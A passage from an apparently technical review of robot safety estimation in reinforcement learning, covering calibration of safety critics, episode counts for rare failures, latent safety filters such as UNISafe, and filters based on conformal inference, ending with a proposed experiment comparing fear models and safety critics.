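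A safety critic needs a different test because it predicts a discounted quantity. For each state, the designer records γᵏ if a failure followed k steps later and 0 if none did, then compares the average with the critic's output. Suppose a critic with γ = 0.7 gives 100 states a value of 0.20, and 40 of them led to a fall exactly four steps later while the other 60 led to none. The average recorded value is 0.4 × 0.24, or about 0.10, so the critic's output is too high. Comparing it with the 40% failure rate instead would make it look too low.

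She also has to leave out states too close to the end of a recording, because a failure might have happened after the recording stopped. With γ = 0.7, a failure more than 20 steps away would add less than 0.001, so 20 remaining steps are plenty. With γ = 0.99, she needs about 460 remaining steps to ensure that an unrecorded failure would add no more than 0.01.

A designer can test a cost value function similarly by comparing it with the average discounted cost of real episodes, as Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did. Reachability values have no corresponding frequency to compare them with. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that these values and barrier scores don't inherently correspond to the probability of staying safe. A designer can check whether a value's sign is right, but a value twice as large doesn't mean twice the risk.

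An action filter makes all these tests harder. If it blocks every action with an estimated danger above 0.1, the episodes contain no evidence about whether those actions were dangerous. A critic whose estimates cause the filter to block half of all safe actions could still look perfectly calibrated on the actions the filter allows. To test the high estimates, the designer has to let through some actions that the filter would block, preferably in a simulator.

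### How many episodes rare failures require

The earlier figure of 299 failure-free episodes for a 1% limit follows from the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes, (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence limit of p ≈ 3/n. Supporting the same 1% limit takes 473 episodes if one failure occurs and 628 if two occur. Confirming that Uesato and colleagues' humanoid falls no more than once in 110,000 episodes would take about 330,000 episodes without a fall.

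These numbers apply to one average over all episodes. Testing calibration takes more episodes, because each group of states needs its own sample. To check that states rated 0.1% are no more dangerous than that, the designer needs about 3,000 episodes that pass through such states without a failure. If only one episode in ten reaches those states, she has to run about 30,000.

Haroon and Fleming report exact upper limits of this kind at 90% confidence, based on 100 test episodes for each of five policies per task. If none of the 500 episodes exceeds the budget, the limit is 0.46%. That limit applies to the average of the five policies, but a designer deploys only one. For a single policy with no violation in 100 episodes, the limit is 2.3%.

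Their experiments also show that a small sample of reliable labels can matter more than a good danger score. When they used only comparisons between runs to set the threshold for choosing training runs, without checking any run against the budget, the resulting policies were safe on only four of 15 tasks. By contrast, flipping up to 30% of the labels used to train the score made it only slightly worse at picking safe runs.

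### What each estimate does in an unfamiliar state

All of these tests concern states like those in the data. In other states, a fear model extrapolates from its two buffers, and its predictions can be very confident. For example, suppose a simple classifier is trained only on cartons tilting forwards, where tilts up to 10 degrees were safe and tilts above 30 were dangerous. It learns log odds of danger of 0.5 × (tilt − 20). For a carton leaning 40 degrees backwards (a tilt of −40), this gives log odds of −30, or a danger of about one in ten trillion, although the carton is about to fall over. A larger network's answer would be less predictable, but not necessarily more cautious. The class-balance correction can't help, because it only rescales the output.

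A bootstrapped critic extrapolates in the same way and also spreads its errors to visited states. The target for a recorded step includes the critic's value for the policy's next action, which may be an action nobody has tried in that state. If that action's true value is 0.60 and the critic estimates 0.05, then with γ = 0.9 the estimate for a state that reliably leads to it in four steps will be 0.36 too low. A fear model's labels come from recorded outcomes, so an error in an unvisited state can't change the labels of visited ones.

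The conservative loss of Bharadhwaj and colleagues reduces this leak for unfamiliar actions in recorded states, but in unfamiliar states the output still depends on how the network extrapolates.

An ensemble can signal that data are missing only if its networks disagree. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a common situation in which the networks agree even though data are missing. They studied world models that compress camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how it will change. They had the models predict 50 steps ahead from unfamiliar states on four simulated tasks, and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five predictors.

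The predicted futures tended to drift back towards familiar latent states, whatever the real robot would have done. As they drifted, the ensemble's disagreement fell while the error relative to the real motion stayed high. In a model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds, the predictions instead became unstable and the networks disagreed strongly. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift is partly visual. If the drift is common, a robot that predicts a spill could predict an upright carton a few steps later, with little sign of uncertainty.

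A recovery policy can also fail in unfamiliar states even when its danger estimate works. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a pole-balancing agent switched to its safety policy before it made a mistake, but still failed. Its goal-reaching policy had taken it to states that the safety policy had rarely visited during pretraining.

### A failure classifier inside a world model

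Researchers have recently combined the two main kinds of estimate. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot to avoid failures that are easy to recognize in an image but hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Their latent safety filter has three parts:

1. A world model learns from recorded images and actions.
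2. A classifier learns to recognize latent states in which a failure has already happened.
3. A reachability value function, trained by bootstrapping on imagined futures, estimates whether the robot can still avoid those states.

If the reachability value is too low, a policy trained to maximize safety takes over. Unlike a fear model, the classifier assesses only the current state, and the reachability value is used to predict future danger.

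The first test of the filter used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. The states from which the car can't avoid a collision could be calculated exactly. The world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, and the filter's safety judgements reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. In a simulated task with a robot arm among objects that could topple, the filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy that imitated demonstrations.

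Random driving covers the car's small environment well, so the high score is mainly evidence about familiar states. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact solution would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. They started each imagined future from a recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps to keep the model's predictions from drifting too far from its data.

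### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered a certain forbidden region. When the model simulated driving into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next simulated image. A filter trained on such simulations would treat the region as safe.

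UNISafe counts a prediction as a failure if the world model's uncertainty about it is too high. The reachability value then steers the robot away from both known failures and unfamiliar situations. To measure uncertainty, an ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and UNISafe subtracts the average spread of the individual networks' predictions from the spread of all the predictions combined. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the difference is zero, because the width reflects randomness in the outcome rather than disagreement between the networks. If the networks predict narrow but different ranges, the difference is high. The fear signals of some driving agents average the widths instead, so they ignore this disagreement.

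UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a way of choosing a cut-off from held-out examples without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Suppose there are 99 held-out recordings:

1. For each recording, find the uncertainty level that only 5% of its steps exceed.
2. Sort the 99 levels from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 95th as the threshold.

If a new recording comes from the same source, its level is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The level therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case UNISafe will flag at most 5% of that recording's steps.

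This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't ensure that UNISafe will detect unfamiliar data, of which there are by definition no examples. An ensemble that gave every prediction the same uncertainty would satisfy the guarantee and never raise an alarm.

In the car test, Seo and colleagues trained UNISafe on 1,000 safe recordings and no failures. It correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. The results depended heavily on the threshold, and raising it by 0.3 cut detection of unsafe states to 43%. A version that checked only whether the predicted state was familiar, and not whether the step leading to it was, detected 56% of unsafe states, as one would expect if the model's predictions tend to return to familiar states.

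They also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows the results of 1,000 attempts per method. CQL and COMBO are offline learning methods with conservative losses, adapted to estimate safety.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% |
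| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe, all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe, disagreement only | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent safety filter. The version that also counted randomness as uncertainty failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. The methods with conservative losses did worse than the ordinary filter. This is consistent with those losses not covering unfamiliar states, but the methods also differed from the filter in other ways. A failure rate of 20% is still high, and Seo and colleagues point out that a familiar prediction can also be wrong.

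### When the networks agree on the wrong answer

After a change in the robot's surroundings, familiar states can lead to unfamiliar outcomes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to the car test, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as during training. The networks had plenty of data from that part of the map, all of it at normal speed, so they made nearly identical wrong predictions. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

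The car also crashed when using a filter of the kind proposed in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. The filter becomes more cautious when an action's safety value turns out higher than the value calculated one step later. Both values came from the same incorrect world model, so they were consistent, and the warning signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

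Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image. It then uses the lowest safety value among all latent states within a certain radius of the next prediction. Large recent errors widen the radius and make the filter more cautious.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a conformal threshold as new data arrive. The filter aims for errors larger than the radius at a chosen share α of steps, and it updates a working value α_t after each step:

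$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. A smaller α_t gives a larger radius. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. A second conformal threshold, calculated before deployment, caps the radius so that the filter doesn't consider absurd states.

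In the slippery zone, the measured error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal then tested four filters on a physical arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using 480 replays of recorded attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter and UNISafe rescued many attempts that would have failed, while the other two rescued few. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best competing filter rescued half as many attempts as theirs. The old images looked normal, which probably explains why UNISafe's ensemble gave little warning.

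UNISafe had the fewest failures in a simulated task with similar disturbances, but it often left the arm stuck. The scene was more complex than in the car task, so the ensemble's predictions often disagreed, and the filter repeatedly switched control to the safety policy.

The new filter's guarantee is weak. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the physical arm's settings, it guarantees only a 75% probability that the error stays within the radius on at least 38% of steps over 100 steps (about seven seconds). The guarantee also assumes that deployment resembles the calibration recordings, which may not hold once the filter starts making recovery movements. The filter has to observe an error before it can widen the radius, so it can't prevent a failure if the first surprising step is already fatal, although starting with the largest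 radius allowed gives some initial protection.

### Predicting falls on unfamiliar ground

Ju and colleagues also tested their fall classifier under changed conditions. They trained it on flat ground, then compared it with SafeFall, a fall predictor designed for humanoid robots, on a simulated four-legged robot that was pushed at random on flat and uneven ground.

| | Ju, flat | SafeFall, flat | Ju, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
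|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed falls | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

Their classifier missed fewer falls and gave earlier warnings, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. It missed more than twice as many falls on uneven ground as on flat ground, even though it used the most pessimistic members of an ensemble and the ensemble's members tended to disagree more in unfamiliar conditions.

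The absolute numbers are uncertain. Ju and colleagues also report that both predictors classified only about 62% of episodes correctly on flat ground, whereas error rates of 8.0% and 7.4% would imply at least 84%, so they may have counted the two measures differently. The comparison also doesn't isolate one cause. SafeFall's labels mark only the last 100 milliseconds before a fall (five steps here) as clearly unsafe, which partly explains its late warnings, and it uses no ensemble.

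### Learning from safe behaviour alone

UNISafe avoids unfamiliar predictions by treating them as failures. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) lowers the value of unfamiliar states without any failure signal. The agent learns from 40 demonstrations in which a person completed the task safely. A classifier estimates the probability that a state resembles the demonstrated ones, and the logarithm of this probability serves as a penalty. The penalty is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The method also makes the Q-value of an unfamiliar state less likely to rise above that of a similar demonstrated state.

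On four Safety Gymnasium tasks, this reduced cost by 30% to 92% compared with plain SAC, but it also greatly reduced reward. On PointGoal, cost fell from 49 to 34 and reward fell from 27.5 to 5.3, while the human demonstrators earned 11.4 with zero cost. Average reward was negative on the two car tasks. Unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for danger because 40 demonstrations leave out most harmless states as well as most harmful ones. The results come from three training runs per task, and cost on one car task varied widely between them (70 ± 73).

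Xue and colleagues also start from safe recordings, but they add simulated violations and label them with a language model's cost function. They checked this function against 100 recorded violations, aiming for it to recognize all of them. By the 3/n rule, the function could recognize all 100 and still miss about 3% of such violations. The check also doesn't test kinds of violation absent from the 100.

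They combined their method with three existing algorithms on 17 tasks. Adding it raised the number of tasks on which each algorithm kept cost within the limit from 0 to 15, from 1 to 12 and from 2 to 8. For the first algorithm, average cost fell from 10.7 to 0.6, where the limit is 1, and average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Another baseline, which used a conservative cost estimate but no simulated failures, had the highest average cost, at 12.6, so pessimism about unfamiliar actions didn't make up for the lack of failures in the data.

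Longer simulations reduced safety on navigation tasks, where the robot's movements were harder to predict. The method therefore also depends on accurate predictions beyond the recorded data. Its cautious cost function helps by marking states near a failure as unsafe, so the model has to predict fewer steps ahead.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a fear model and a safety critic on the same unvisited states. In the closest comparison, by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, bootstrapped predictors did better than outcome classifiers on tasks absent from training. Both used the same internal features of robot control models, and the scores are averages over 21 random divisions of the tasks. But the predictors and classifiers estimated success over a whole episode, not failure within a fixed number of steps, and the policies didn't change in response to the predictions.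 *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* plots several safety critics beside the exact safety value for an object moving along a line, which makes errors in any state visible, but it doesn't include a fear model.

A direct test could use a simulated robot that is subject to random disturbances and that researchers can place in any state. They would record episodes from one fixed policy, remove every episode that enters a chosen region, and train the fear model and the critic on the rest with the same network design. Both models also need the same target, such as the probability of failure within 20 steps, or differences in discounting would look like differences in accuracy. The fear model would learn from labels, with the class-balance correction. The critic would learn by bootstrapping, with the number of steps left as an extra input, so that its estimate for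 20 steps builds on its estimate for 19.

The researchers would then place the robot in, say, 200 states inside the removed region and run the policy 1,000 times from each. For a true failure probability of 5%, this gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. They would do the same for two sets of 200 familiar states, one far from the region and one just outside it. If bootstrapping propagates errors backwards, the critic should be less accurate than the fear model just outside the region, even if the two are equally accurate far from it.

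A second round would keep the data complete but change the dynamics, for example by making the floor slippery. In a third round, each estimate would filter the actions of a policy that is still learning. Such a policy tends to exploit underestimates, so average accuracy over 200 randomly chosen states may not predict how often the policy fails.
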